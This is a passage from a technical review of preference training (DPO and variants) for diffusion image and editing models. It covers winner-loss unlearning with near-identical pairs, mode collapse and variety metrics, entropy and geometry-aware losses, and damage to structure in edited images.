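Matched pairs restored most of the motion, but the other three scores fell below those of DPO on independent pairs. Wu and colleagues attribute this to matched pairs being less varied and to the model unlearning real data. In much of the frame, both copies are almost identical to the real video, which the model should keep learning from. But faults elsewhere in the loser disturb the model's predictions even in these good regions. The model's error in these regions is therefore higher for the loser than for the winner, so the push against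 the loser outweighs the push toward the winner, and the model gets worse at denoising real content. Using the same noise for both clips, as most implementations do, makes this happen at every step, not just on average.

They checked the premise on FLUX.1-dev with 5,195 real photographs. They blurred a central patch covering 6.25% of each image's latent, the compressed form the model works in, and left the rest unchanged. With the same noise added to both versions, the model's error outside the patch was higher for the blurred version, and stronger blur widened the gap.

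The test measures FLUX before any preference training, so it shows only a precondition for unlearning. A larger error on the loser causes unlearning only if the loser's gradient is also aligned closely enough with the winner's. Suppose the loser has the same error as the winner plus an unrelated extra part, so that the winner's gradient is (1, 0) and the loser's is (1, 1). The loser's gradient is longer, but g_w·g_l equals |g_w|², so the winner loss doesn't change. Training on matched pairs also raised every score except motion well above its starting point, so any unlearning did not cancel the benefit of training.

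Labelling each segment separately recovered the lost quality. Annotators compared the two clips second by second, and segments they judged equal contributed nothing to the training loss. In more than 60% of the pairs, each clip won at least one segment, so a single label for the whole clip would have rewarded faults in the preferred clip. Labelling 10,000 pairs this way took about as long as giving 30,000 pairs one label each.

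When Wu and colleagues reduced the segment labels to one majority vote per clip, visual quality fell back to 0.342, so more careful annotation can't explain the gain. The gain could come from dropping the tied segments, which would reduce unlearning, or from correcting wrong labels. The experiment doesn't separate the two. Even a segment with a clear winner contains many shared pixels, and the paper describes labels for individual pixels as the ideal.

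### A penalty for losing the winner

*Temporal Concentration from Rollout Errors* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, July 2026) applies the one-step condition directly to text-to-video generation. The winner is a real video, and the loser is what the current model produces when it denoises a noised copy of that video. The method needs no human labels, but its pairs are nearly identical by design.

According to their analysis, similar inputs make the network respond to weight changes in similar ways, so the winner's and loser's gradients point in similar directions. Each gradient's length also grows with the denoising error, and a pretrained model should already denoise the winner well. The loser's gradient is then longer than the winner's and almost parallel to it, which raises the winner loss.

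Similar pairs don't always produce gradients that point the same way, because the errors can differ in direction even when the network responds in the same way. The loser's gradient might also be the shorter one, if the model finds its own smooth reconstruction easier to denoise than real footage. The training curve gives more direct evidence, since the winner loss rose significantly late in training when there was no safeguard. That timing is consistent with the loser's gradient being longer, because raising the loser's error also lengthens its gradient.

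The safeguard is a winner-preservation penalty, which follows an earlier proposal in *Smaug*. It replaces the margin in the DPO loss with

L_w − L_l + lambda · max(0, L_w)

The extra term is zero while the model denoises the winner at least as well as the reference model does. If the model does worse, L_w becomes positive and the winner's gradient is multiplied by 1 + lambda. With this penalty, L_w stayed near or below zero. The formula here follows the paper's description because the final loss printed in the paper has a reversed sign, which would reward the wrong video.

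In the one-step formula, the penalty changes the gain from |g_w|² to (1 + lambda) · |g_w|². For the gradients (1, 0) and (2, 1), lambda would have to be greater than 1 to keep the winner loss from rising. With lambda at 0.1, which seems to be the value in the experiments, the loss would still rise by 0.09, compared with 0.1 without the penalty. If such a small penalty was enough in the actual run, the overlap there was probably only slightly above the level at which the winner loss starts to rise.

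Liu and colleagues also found that the near-identical losers were useful. On prompts from MotionBench, which emphasises movement, the visual authenticity score was 0.830 with newly generated clips as losers and 0.862 with reconstructions. It rose to 0.876 when training used only the stretch of each video with the largest reconstruction error. The ablations vary the losers and the choice of frames but not the penalty, so they don't show how much the penalty contributes to quality.

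### When the gradients of shared regions cancel

In *Di3PO* (February 2026), Reddy, Malhi and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about similar pairs. They wanted to teach SDXL to spell words correctly in images. If the two images in a pair also differ in background and lighting, the pair doesn't isolate the difference that caused the preference. They therefore used another generator, Imagen 3, to make a single wide picture with two panels that had the same background, with a word spelled correctly in one panel and misspelled in the other. They then cut the picture in half to get a winner and a loser.

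Their argument is that the gradients from the shared background are the same for both images and cancel in the subtraction. Only the lettering is left to train on. This requires three things:

- Both images must receive the same noise at the same step. Otherwise the noisy backgrounds differ even if the originals are identical.
- The backgrounds must match exactly. The Di3PO pairs come close, but an automatic check by Gemini 2.5 decided which to keep, and one of the examples in its instructions passes a pair whose backgrounds differ slightly in colour.
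- The model's predictions for the background must not depend on the lettering. Image generators don't satisfy this, because they process the picture as a whole.

The blur test in *DenseDPO* isolates the last requirement. The noise was the same, and so were the latents outside the patch, but the errors outside the patch still differed. In a language model, the first difference between two responses can't affect predictions for the text before it, because the model hasn't reached it yet. In an image, every part can affect the prediction for every other part, so no region is protected from a difference elsewhere.

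Small mismatches matter when the shared region is large. Suppose the winner's background gradient is ten times as long as its lettering gradient, and the gradients of the background and the two words are mutually perpendicular. If the loser's background gradient is 1% longer than the winner's, the damage to the background cancels the gain on the winner's lettering. A larger mismatch makes the winner's loss rise.

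Even perfect cancellation doesn't protect the background. Let b be the gradient from the shared region, and u_w and u_l the gradients from the two versions of the word, so that g_w = b + u_w and g_l = b + u_l. The update contains only u_w − u_l, but these weights also draw the background, whose loss changes by

−eta · b·(u_w − u_l)

Cancellation can help because it removes the direct push on the background, but it can also hurt because it removes any push that would correct accidental damage there. Editing pairs carry the same risk because they share a source image.

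The method still improved spelling. Reddy and colleagues trained on only 300 near-identical pairs and tested on 2,000 prompts, using text-recognition software to read the words in the generated images. The word error rate of SDXL fell from 0.722 to 0.646. SFT on the winners left it at 0.721, and DPO on pairs with different backgrounds raised it to 0.745. The method also lowered the error rate of Stable Diffusion 3 from 0.676 to 0.576. Near-identical pairs therefore taught the intended skill better than ordinary ones, but these measures cover only the text and would not detect damage to the rest of the picture.

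Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*, measured both. They started with images of people whose anatomy annotators had approved, then introduced an error such as a malformed hand to make the loser. Their dataset has more than 10,000 pairs, which are almost identical outside the altered region. Plain DPO on these pairs reduced the share of FLUX.1-dev images with anatomical errors from 41.7% to 29.3%, as judged by Gemini-3-Pro, while DPO on rankings of independently generated images left it at 41.5%. However, training on the near-identical pairs also lowered the score on HPS v3, a newer version of the HPS preference model, from 10.307 to 9.680.

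According to the paper, plain DPO consistently degrades overall quality, but in its SDXL results, DPO on the same pairs raised HPS v3 from 6.371 to 6.526. SFT on the winners raised the score more, to 7.233. Near-identical pairs therefore made one model worse overall and limited the improvement of another.

On FLUX, most of the damage came from continuing to push similar images apart after the useful correction was complete. Giving the altered region more weight in the objective raised HPS v3 only slightly, to 9.717. Training towards a small fixed margin, instead of rewarding ever larger ones, restored it to 10.355, although 33.7% of images then had anatomical errors. Combining the two changes gave an HPS v3 of 10.360 and an error rate of 28.9%. When the target margin was ten or more times larger, quality dropped substantially again, with little further improvement in anatomy.

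## How preference training narrows the range of outputs

Mode collapse is visible only across several images generated from the same prompt. After preference training, a model might draw a better portrait from every seed than it did before, but with the same face, pose and lighting each time. The DPO loss doesn't measure this repetition, because it is computed on one pair at a time and never compares the model's outputs for a prompt with each other.

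### Three changes that researchers call collapse

Strictly, mode collapse means that a model produces fewer kinds of good image. Researchers also use the term when a model converges on a style that preference scorers rate highly, such as saturated colour or strong light, regardless of the prompt. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at what the score is meant to measure. Some researchers also use "mode collapse" to describe images broken by noise, blur or distorted shapes, like those that appeared alongside double degradation on SD 1.5.

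The usual measures respond to these changes differently:

| Change | Differences between seeds | Preference scores | FID (distance from real images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer kinds of good image | fall | can rise | usually rises |
| Convergence on a favoured style | can fall or stay the same | rise | usually rises |
| Broken images | can rise | fall eventually | rises |

### How to measure variety

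Most measures of variety start from a batch of images that the model generates from one prompt with different seeds:

- Mean pairwise LPIPS distance compares every pair in the batch and takes the average. LPIPS measures how different two images look, using the internal activations of a vision network with weights fitted to human judgements. Ten images give 45 pairs.
- DINO feature variance uses DINO, a vision network trained without labels, to turn each image into a vector, and measures how widely the vectors spread around their average. It responds more to content than to texture.
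- The Vendi score estimates how many distinct images the batch effectively contains. It takes the table of similarities between all n images, divides it by n, and computes the exponential of the entropy of its eigenvalues. The score is 1 if all the images are identical and n if they have nothing in common.

None of these checks quality. Ten images ruined by different noise can score as more varied than ten good photographs of the same dog.

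Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a large set of generated images with a set of real ones. It summarises each set by the mean and covariance of its features in a classifier network, and measures the distance between the two summaries. With a single feature, the formula would be

FID = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

Suppose the real images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A model that shifts its average style by 0.5 but keeps its full variety gets an FID of 0.25, and so does a model that keeps the same average style but has half the standard deviation. A rise in FID therefore shows that the outputs have moved away from the real images, but not whether they have become less varied. FID also pools images from thousands of prompts, so differences between prompts can hide a loss of variety within each one.

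### What the ideal solution predicts

Some narrowing is part of DPO's goal. The ideal solution multiplies each image's reference probability by exp(reward / beta), so better images gain probability at the expense of worse ones. Suppose a prompt has three types of image, with reference shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8:

| | Type A (reward 1.0) | Type B (reward 1.2) | Type C (reward 0.8) | Average reward | Effective number of types |
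|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.02 | 2.80 |
| Ideal solution, beta = 1 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 1.04 | 2.75 |
| Ideal solution, beta = 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 1.16 | 1.70 |

The last column is the Vendi score of a large sample in which images of the same type are identical and images of different types have nothing in common. At beta = 0.1, the average reward rises by 0.14, and the effective number of types, initially 2.8, falls by more than one.

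Beta has this effect because training multiplies the ratio between two types by exp(reward gap / beta). The reward gap between types A and B is 0.2, so the factor is 1.22 at beta = 1 and 7.39 at beta = 0.1.

If two types have the same reward, the factor is 1 and their ratio doesn't change. The ideal solution therefore never narrows the choice between equally good images. It doesn't correct an imbalance in the reference model either, so a type that was rare before training stays rare relative to others of equal reward.

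The KL penalty also only weakly discourages the model from dropping a whole type. If the model dropped type C and kept A and B in their old proportions, KL(p ‖ p_ref) would be −log(0.8) = 0.22. At beta = 0.1, the penalty is 0.022 in units of reward, while the average reward rises by 0.055, from 1.02 to 1.075. At beta = 1, the penalty is 0.22, which is larger than the gain in reward, so dropping the type lowers the objective. The reversed divergence, KL(p_ref ‖ p), would be infinite because it averages over everything the reference model produces, including type C.

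These figures assume that training recovers the true rewards. With one-sided labels it doesn't. If type B wins every recorded comparison with type A, the best-fitting gap is infinite, and the ideal solution gives A a share of zero at any beta. To avoid this, Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023). Its loss is the squared distance from a fixed target:

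(h − 1 / (2 · beta))²

Here h is the winner's log-ratio to the reference model minus the loser's. At beta = 1 the target is 0.5, so a one-sided label multiplies the odds of the winner over the loser by 1.65. At beta = 0.1 the target is 5 and the factor is 148. This change is large but finite, and beta again controls its size.

Image data are less extreme than the data assumed in this argument. Most individual pairs have a single label, but the network learns from many similar pairs, and when annotators disagree about them, their labels push the network in opposite directions. The risk is greatest where the labels all agree, for instance because they came from an automatic scorer that consistently gives higher scores to the same kind of image.

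### Evidence from image models

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, compared the variety of images produced during training by standard DPO and by their own method, Anisotropic Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization (APO). They measured variety by mean pairwise LPIPS distance and DINO feature variance. DPO scored lower on both measures throughout, and the gap widened as training went on. They describe the distribution under DPO as contracting towards narrow, reward-seeking modes. Since both measures compare images directly, this is the closest evidence of mode collapse under ordinary offline DPO, which trains on a fixed dataset. However, the paper plots the curves without giving numbers, so the size of the drop in variety is hard to compare with other work.

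FID was also measured against photographs from COCO, a standard collection of captioned everyday scenes. On SD 1.5, it generally rose under Diffusion-DPO, Diffusion-KTO (which learns from separate good and bad images instead of pairs), InPO and Diffusion-SDPO, with the largest rise under Diffusion-DPO. Under APO, it fell from about 20 to about 16.65, so preference training does not always raise FID.

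In *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*, Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that every preference method they tested raised FID. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 100 steps and generated 30,000 images from COCO captions. The original model had an FID of 13.05. Diffusion-DPO raised it to 18.02, DSPO to 18.28, and their own method, DDSPO, to 16.39. Diffusion-DPO also raised the GenEval score from 0.4245 to 0.4841, so the model followed prompts better as its images moved away from the COCO photographs.

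The rise doesn't establish that the models lost variety. Inception Score is high when a classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary across the set, and it hardly changed under Diffusion-DPO (36.76 to 36.64). The model evidently kept its range of subjects, although this score wouldn't detect whether ten requests for a dog produced ten similar dogs.

Kim, Lyu and colleagues attribute part of the rise to the training prompts, which came from DiffusionDB, a collection of user-written Stable Diffusion prompts. Images that the original model generated from DiffusionDB prompts had an FID of 64.06 against the COCO photographs. A model that drifts towards such images would score worse on COCO even if its outputs stayed equally varied. But much of that 64.06 must come from differences in subject matter, and the trained models were still generating images from COCO captions. The explanation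 is therefore plausible, but we can't tell from this figure how much of the rise it accounts for.

*SEE-DPO* (Shekhar, Singh and Zhang, 2025) compared offline and online training by testing three methods on SD 1.5, each with and without an added entropy term. Diffusion-DPO trained on the fixed Pick-a-Pic data. D3PO and SPO trained online, meaning the model generated new images, a scoring model ranked them, and DPO trained on the resulting pairs. D3PO applies one preference between finished images to every denoising step, while SPO gives each step its own preference, using a scorer that can judge noisy images.

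For each of 500 prompts, a base image and ten others were generated from different seeds. More varied images have a higher RMSE, which measures the typical difference between their pixels, and a lower SSIM, which measures how similar their structure is.

| Model | RMSE | SSIM | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 0.3745 | 0.2100 | not given |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.3736 | 0.2406 | 0.139 |
| Diffusion-DPO with entropy term | 0.4299 | 0.2056 | 0.333 |
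| D3PO | 0.2455 | 0.4190 | −0.209 |
| D3PO with entropy term | 0.3052 | 0.3183 | −0.003 |
| SPO | 0.4446 | 0.1666 | 0.191 |
| SPO with entropy term | 0.4383 | 0.1575 | 0.585 |

Offline Diffusion-DPO left RMSE almost unchanged and made the images slightly more alike in structure. D3PO cut RMSE by a third and doubled SSIM. SPO's images appear more varied than the original model's, but noise and distortion also increase pixel differences, and Shekhar and colleagues found both in images from existing methods. They chose pixel measures because different-looking images from the same prompt often have similar embeddings.

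### Why repeated rounds make it worse

In online training, the model's outputs become its next training data, so any narrowing feeds into the next round. In the D3PO runs, the reward kept rising while the images became noisy and repetitive. SPO's reward fell instead and stayed low. Shekhar and colleagues saw neither pattern in offline Diffusion-DPO, and suggest that its much larger dataset delayed overfitting. That dataset had over 800,000 images, while D3PO and SPO used 4,000 prompts. Because Diffusion-DPO differed from the other two in both the amount of data and the use of online rounds, this comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

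Experiments with language models come closer to isolating the effect of online rounds. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, in a fixed format. Even before training, the model chose the name "Astrid" more than 10% of the time. They then trained it with DPO, using correctly formatted answers as winners and incorrectly formatted ones as losers. Diversity is the number of distinct values divided by the number of valid answers, averaged over the three attributes:

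| Training | Diversity | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.07% | 45.51% |
| SFT | 17.43% | 99.58% |
| DPO | 20.44% | 99.25% |
| Online SFT | 17.10% | 99.54% |
| Online DPO | 8.54% | 99.99% |

The fall from 24.07% to 20.44% under offline DPO is misleading because fewer than half of the original model's answers were valid, and a smaller sample has fewer repeats. Each model gave 10,000 answers in total. Multiplying the columns gives about 1,100 distinct values per attribute for the original model and 2,000 for offline DPO. Online DPO did narrow the range of outputs, producing only about 850 distinct values from more than twice as many valid answers as the original model.

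Every valid answer had the same reward, so the ideal solution would have kept the names in the same proportions as before training. The cause of this result must therefore be in the training process, and Lanchantin and colleagues point to the loop in which less varied outputs become less varied training data. Online SFT had a similar loop but ended with twice the diversity of online DPO, so the choice of loss also matters.

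Preference training can also skew word choice. In another experiment, the model had to list five words for a story with a given title, and it was trained with DPO on the answers that a reward model scored highest and lowest. In 16 answers for the title "The Eyes of the World", the trained model used only 31 different words. "Witness" appeared 11 times and "global" 10 times.

Online reinforcement learning trains a generator directly on a reward model's scores instead of on preference pairs. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes image models that converge on a single style or on overexposed pictures when trained this way. The paper introduces DivGenBench, a benchmark for this loss of variety, and D2-Align, a remedy that learns a correction in the frozen reward model's embedding space and applies it to the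 reward during training. The collapse happens because the generator exploits the scorer's biases. D3PO and SPO share that risk because a scorer labels their pairs, but offline Diffusion-DPO doesn't use one during training. Findings from online reinforcement learning therefore shouldn't count as evidence about offline DPO.

### An entropy term

Shekhar and colleagues argue that the KL penalty can't preserve enough variety because the pretrained model isn't varied enough to begin with. They add a reward for entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability. The goal becomes

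average reward − beta · [ KL(p ‖ p_ref) − gamma · entropy(p) ]

and its ideal solution is proportional to

p_ref^(1 / (1 + gamma)) · exp( r / (beta · (1 + gamma)) )

The first factor flattens the reference distribution, which raises the share of rare images. In the loss, the method multiplies the model's denoising errors by 1 + gamma and leaves the reference model's errors unchanged.

The entropy term also multiplies beta by 1 + gamma, as the second factor shows, although the paper presents the flattening as its only effect. In the example with three image types, beta = 0.1 and gamma = 3 give shares of 0.34, 0.49 and 0.16, or 2.75 effective types, compared with 1.70 without the entropy term. Raising beta to 0.4 without the entropy term gives 2.62, so most of the recovery in this example comes from the larger beta.

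In the image tests, the entropy term improved every ImageReward score. It raised RMSE for Diffusion-DPO and D3PO but slightly lowered it for SPO. In a user study with ten participants, the entropy versions gained at least 6% on diversity for all three methods. Setting gamma to −0.5, which sharpens the reference distribution instead of flattening it, made D3PO overfit early and gave repetitive images with Diffusion-DPO. This supports the link between the entropy term and variety, but the ablations vary gamma at a fixed beta and beta at gamma = 3, so they don't separate the effect of the flattening from that of the increase in beta.

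### Different weights for different directions

APO changes how the loss measures denoising error. Wang and colleagues start from the idea that natural images lie near a thin surface in the space of all possible images. Moving along the surface turns one plausible image into another, while moving off it produces an implausible one. They argue that because Diffusion-DPO treats errors in all directions alike, it restrains harmless changes along the surface too much and harmful changes away from it too little.

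To tell the directions apart, they use the reference model's Jacobian J, a matrix that describes how its noise prediction changes when the noisy image changes slightly. The prediction changes quickly for movements off the surface and slowly for movements along it. If d is the gap between the true and the predicted noise, APO replaces each squared error ‖d‖² in the loss with

‖d‖² + lambda · ‖Jᵀd‖²

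An error in a direction where J has singular value s then has a weight of 1 + lambda · s². With lambda = 0.8, the setting for SD 1.5, the weight is 8.2 when s = 3 and 1.008 when s = 0.1.

Computing J for a large network takes too much compute, so the method adds a tiny random change to the noisy image, runs the reference model once more, and estimates the extra term from the change in the model's prediction. Peak memory rises by about 5%. Training SD 1.5 with APO took 112.7 GPU hours, compared with 205.6 for Diffusion-DPO, because APO needed 900 steps instead of around 2,000.

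In a small demonstration, Wang and colleagues trained a diffusion model on points from a circle in a 32-dimensional space and taught it to prefer the right half. DPO moved the points to the right but left many of them off the circle, while APO kept them on it. On SD 1.5 with the HPS v2 prompts, APO scored 0.689 on ImageReward and 22.01 on PickScore, compared with 0.343 and 21.55 for Diffusion-DPO. APO's outputs were also more varied, as measured by LPIPS and DINO.

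The formula doesn't fully explain these results. The extra weight applies to the loser as well as the winner, so it also strengthens the push away from the loser in the directions that APO is supposed to protect. The benefit is also sensitive to lambda. At lambda = 0.4, PickScore was 21.43, lower than with plain Diffusion-DPO, although ImageReward was still much higher.

### Targets from the model's own predictions

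DDSPO keeps the form of the Diffusion-DPO loss but replaces the true noise with predictions from two denoising models, one representing preferred behaviour and the other rejected. One version gets these predictions by fine-tuning one model on preferred samples and another on rejected samples. The version in the FID comparison needs no human labels. It uses the reference model for both predictions, giving it the full prompt for the preferred one and the same prompt with 40% to 70% of the words removed for the rejected one.

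In this second version, the reference model's error on the winner is zero by construction. The winner loss is then the squared distance between the new model's prediction and the reference model's, which starts at zero. The winner term therefore keeps the model near its starting point, while the loser term pushes it away from what a vaguer prompt would produce.

That would explain why FID rose less under DDSPO than under Diffusion-DPO. The comparison used a beta of 16,000 for DDSPO and 8,000 for Diffusion-DPO, each chosen as the best balance for its method. The values aren't strictly comparable because the two losses use different targets, but DDSPO's higher beta may also have contributed. Too small a beta damaged image quality with both methods.

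### Choosing pairs for variety

Lanchantin and colleagues keep the DPO loss but change how the preference pairs are chosen. Their method, DivPO, samples many answers to a prompt and scores them with a reward model. It then picks the rarest of the high-scoring answers as the winner and the most common of the low-scoring answers as the loser. A threshold sets how close to the top or bottom of the score range an answer must be to qualify. The method can measure rarity using the model's own probabilities, word frequencies or another language model.

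In the invented-person task, online DivPO reached a diversity of 54.14% with 99.80% valid answers, compared with a diversity of 8.54% for online DPO. For the story title "The Eyes of the World", it used 58 different words instead of 31, at the same average reward. Across all the story titles, however, a threshold of 30% gave 74.6% more diversity than DPO but 6.4% lower quality.

The same approach could work for images. An image generator can't readily compute the probability of its outputs, so the method would need a distance such as LPIPS to find rare outputs. Pixel distance would be a poor choice because it would favour broken images. Even with a better measure, the reward threshold would have to exclude broken images.

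### Other divergences and the case for seeking a single mode

Replacing the KL penalty can also preserve variety. DPO's usual penalty is the reverse KL, KL(p ‖ p_ref), and the forward KL is KL(p_ref ‖ p). Lanchantin and colleagues cite 2023 experiments with language models in which the reverse KL gave the best accuracy but the worst diversity, while the forward KL gave the best diversity with somewhat lower accuracy. This matches the example above, where dropping type C increased the reverse KL only slightly but made the forward KL infinite.

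*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* argues instead that a model should concentrate on what people like most. Its argument concerns the distance between the trained model and the ideal solution, not the penalty for leaving the reference model. The paper proves that, with many samples per prompt drawn from the reference model, Diffusion-DPO in effect minimises the forward KL, which averages over the ideal solution. This divergence heavily penalises a model for missing anything in the ideal solution, so a model that can't match it exactly spreads out to cover everything. According to the paper, this produces blurry or diluted images that lie between the modes people prefer.

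The paper's method, DMPO, instead minimises the reverse KL, which averages over the model's own outputs. A model can then leave out part of the ideal solution and incur only a limited penalty. If the ideal solution had two separate modes with shares of 0.6 and 0.4, a model that fitted only the larger one perfectly would have a divergence of −log(0.6) = 0.51. Both divergences are zero at the same ideal solution, so the choice between them matters only when the model can't reach it.

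This can be consistent with the finding that DPO narrows a model's range, although the two seem to conflict. With a low beta, the ideal solution is narrow, so a model that covers all of it is narrow too. The proof also assumes that the data comes from the reference model, but most Pick-a-Pic images come from other generators, and each training example has only two images.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Pick-a-Pic prompts, DMPO had a mean ImageReward of 0.5415, compared with 0.0750 for Diffusion-DPO. The difference was much smaller on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, at 1.2456 for DMPO and 1.2241 for Diffusion-DPO. According to the paper, DMPO also improves diversity, but preference scores like these don't measure it.

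Nor do the scores show that mode-seeking caused the improvement. With u = −beta · (L_w − L_l), the DMPO loss is

sigmoid(u) · log( sigmoid(u) / (1 − alpha) ) + sigmoid(−u) · log( sigmoid(−u) / alpha )

At alpha = 0.01, the DMPO loss is lowest at u = 4.6, where the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 99%, and rises beyond that point. DMPO therefore has a finite target, like IPO, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin widens. Comparing DMPO with Diffusion-DPO changes both the divergence and the target.

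The paper's own demonstration shows how mode-seeking can reduce variety. The preferred data came from two clusters of points, one with 60% of the data and the other with 40%. After training, Diffusion-DPO's samples were spread widely, while DMPO's gathered around the larger cluster. The paper describes DMPO's result as better alignment, even though it neglects the smaller cluster. That may be acceptable to a user who wants one good image, but it leaves fewer choices for someone who generates ten and picks among them.

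## Damage to structure in generated and edited images

A model can keep all its variety and still lose structural fidelity. In an image generated from a prompt, structural fidelity covers layout, anatomy and the number of objects. When a model edits an existing image, called the source, fidelity also covers whatever the instruction didn't ask to change, such as a person's identity or the background.

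The DPO loss has no term for structural damage. An editing model receives the source image and the instruction as inputs, but the loss never compares the edited image with its source. Whether training protects structure therefore depends on which images are preferred in the training pairs.

### Measuring structure in generated images

GenEval's overall score averages six tasks, so it can hide a weakness in one of them. Meituan's *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) lists FLUX.1-dev at 0.66 overall but only 0.22 for position, and HunyuanImage-3.0 at 0.72 overall but 0.48 for counting. Fu and colleagues' tests of Diffusion-SDPO, covered below, include a drop in GenEval score on FLUX.1-dev and editing scores for the Ovis-U1 model.

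GenEval wouldn't detect a hand with six fingers. To find such errors, researchers need human raters or a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. Meituan's raters scored images from 400 prompts for plausibility, taking off points for distorted anatomy, unnatural proportions and impossible spatial arrangements.

### Measuring what an edit should leave alone

Some editing benchmarks supply a mask that marks the region an edit may change. Everything outside the mask should match the source, and several measures compare the two:

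- PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) expresses the mean squared pixel difference in decibels. Higher is better, and a gain of 1 decibel means that the squared difference fell by about a fifth.
- SSIM compares brightness, contrast and local patterns in small windows, and equals 1 for identical pictures.
- LPIPS, the perceptual distance used earlier to measure variety, should be as low as possible here.
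- Face similarity compares the vectors that a face-recognition network computes for the face before and after the edit.

Pixel measures can miss a serious error in a small area. Suppose an edit makes the whole background slightly brighter, by 5 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. The mean squared difference is 25, and PSNR is 34.2 decibels. Another edit copies the background exactly except for a face that fills 3% of it, which it redraws with a typical pixel error of 25 levels. Its mean squared difference is 18.75 and its PSNR is 35.4 decibels, so it scores better than the edit that only changed the brightness.

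Pixel measures can also fall without visible damage. In *DuET*, Troeshestova, Ustyuzhanin and Kastryulin (2026) tested an editing method that, for some of its 50 denoising steps, ignores the source image and works from a written description of the result. They scored 35 settings of the model FLUX2-Klein 4B with SSIM and with a GPT judge, which rated only whether the unedited content looked unchanged. SSIM fell from 0.815 to about 0.786 before the judge's ratings began to drop. *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing* (2026) tests similar switching with paired comparisons. SSIM fell significantly in every configuration, while GPT-4.1's preservation score fell significantly in only one comparison.

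GPT was the judge in both cases, so the results do not measure what people notice. A score from 0 to 10 may also be too coarse to capture small changes. The threshold also does not carry over to other models, since the larger FLUX2-Klein 9B starts at an SSIM of 0.939 on the same benchmark.

Human raters can judge preservation directly. Meituan's raters compared pairs of edits for consistency, which means keeping layout, texture, colour tone and identity the same outside the edited region. Many automatic scores measure preservation less specifically. Troeshestova and colleagues compute the semantic consistency score on GEdit-Bench as the lower of two ratings, one for following the instruction and one for preserving the rest of the image. A rise in this score could therefore come from either rating.

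### Why one label per pair protects structure poorly

Suppose a photograph shows a woman in a green coat, and the instruction is to make the coat red. One edit makes the coat evenly red but also slims and smooths her face, so she no longer looks like the same person. Another keeps her face but leaves green patches on the collar. An annotator prefers the first edit because its coat is better, but the dataset records only the preference, not the reason for it.

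Denoising error is a sum over all positions in the picture, so the winner loss has a part for each region:

L_w = L_w(coat) + L_w(face) + L_w(rest)

The loser loss splits in the same way, and the same weight multiplies every part of both losses. The training step therefore teaches the model to produce the winner's wrong face along with its red coat, and pushes it away from the loser's correct face as well as its patchy collar.

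One such pair does little harm if other pairs push the other way. If the quality of the coat had nothing to do with the face, annotators who ignored faces would choose the altered one about half the time. But an edit that redraws more of the picture may do better on the coat and worse on the face. Suppose the reference model produces four kinds of result in the proportions below, and that a good coat is worth 1 unit of reward. The other columns give DPO's ideal solution at beta = 0.25 if annotators ignore the face, if they like the altered face (worth +0.4), or if they dislike it (−0.4):

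| Result | Reference model | Face ignored | Altered face liked | Altered face disliked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good coat, same face | 30% | 49% | 17% | 82% |
| Good coat, altered face | 30% | 49% | 83% | 16% |
| Patchy coat, same face | 36% | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Patchy coat, altered face | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reference model alters the face in 34% of its edits. If annotators look only at the coat, training raises that share to about half, even if the training is perfect and nobody prefers the altered face. If annotators also mildly prefer the altered face because it is smoother, with a reward of 0.4, it wins 60% of comparisons between equally good coats and appears in 83% of the results. An equally mild dislike cuts the share to about a sixth, so preference data can preserve the person's identity if annotators check for it.

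Results from Troeshestova and colleagues suggest a trade-off between following the instruction and preserving the rest of the image. When their method did not use the source image from step 5 onwards, the score for carrying out the instruction rose from 74.05 to 81.84 out of 100, while SSIM outside the edited region fell from 0.82 to 0.54. However, they compared different sampler settings, whereas an annotator compares different results from one setting.

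Pairs that differ only in the coat would remove the ambiguity, though similar pairs bring overlap problems. Reddy and colleagues compare making such pairs to high-fidelity editing, where one thing must change and the rest must stay the same. An editing model that alters faces is therefore a poor tool for making the pairs that would correct it.

### Double degradation in FireRed-Image-Edit

The *FireRed-Image-Edit-1.0 Technical Report*, which a team at the Chinese company Xiaohongshu published in February 2026, describes double degradation in a large editing model. The team trained the model on more than 100 million samples, split evenly between text-to-image generation and editing. They then applied SFT, 5,000 steps of DPO on about 60,000 samples, and a short stage of online reinforcement learning.

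The FireRed team found that the winner and loser losses often rose together during DPO. They concluded that the model was getting worse at producing the preferred images while moving away from the rejected ones, and that penalising bad samples is not enough to guide it towards good ones. This matches what Fu and colleagues saw on SD 1.5, although the FireRed team shows no loss curves.

Their repair, which they call Positive Sample Reinforcement, changes the loss in two ways. It multiplies the winner loss by a factor omega greater than 1, and it adds an SFT term:

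loss = −[ log sigmoid( beta · (L_l − omega · L_w) ) − lambda · (model's error on the winner) ]

The printed minus sign before lambda is correct because the minus sign outside the brackets reverses it. The term therefore adds lambda times the error on the winner to the loss, which penalizes that error.

With omega above 1, a rise shared by both losses no longer cancels. With omega = 1.5, beta = 5 and lambda = 0, the three earlier examples that shared an ordinary DPO loss of 0.127 now have different losses:

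| L_w | L_l | Loss with omega = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.030 |
| −0.2 | +0.2 | 0.079 |
| +0.2 | +0.6 | 0.201 |

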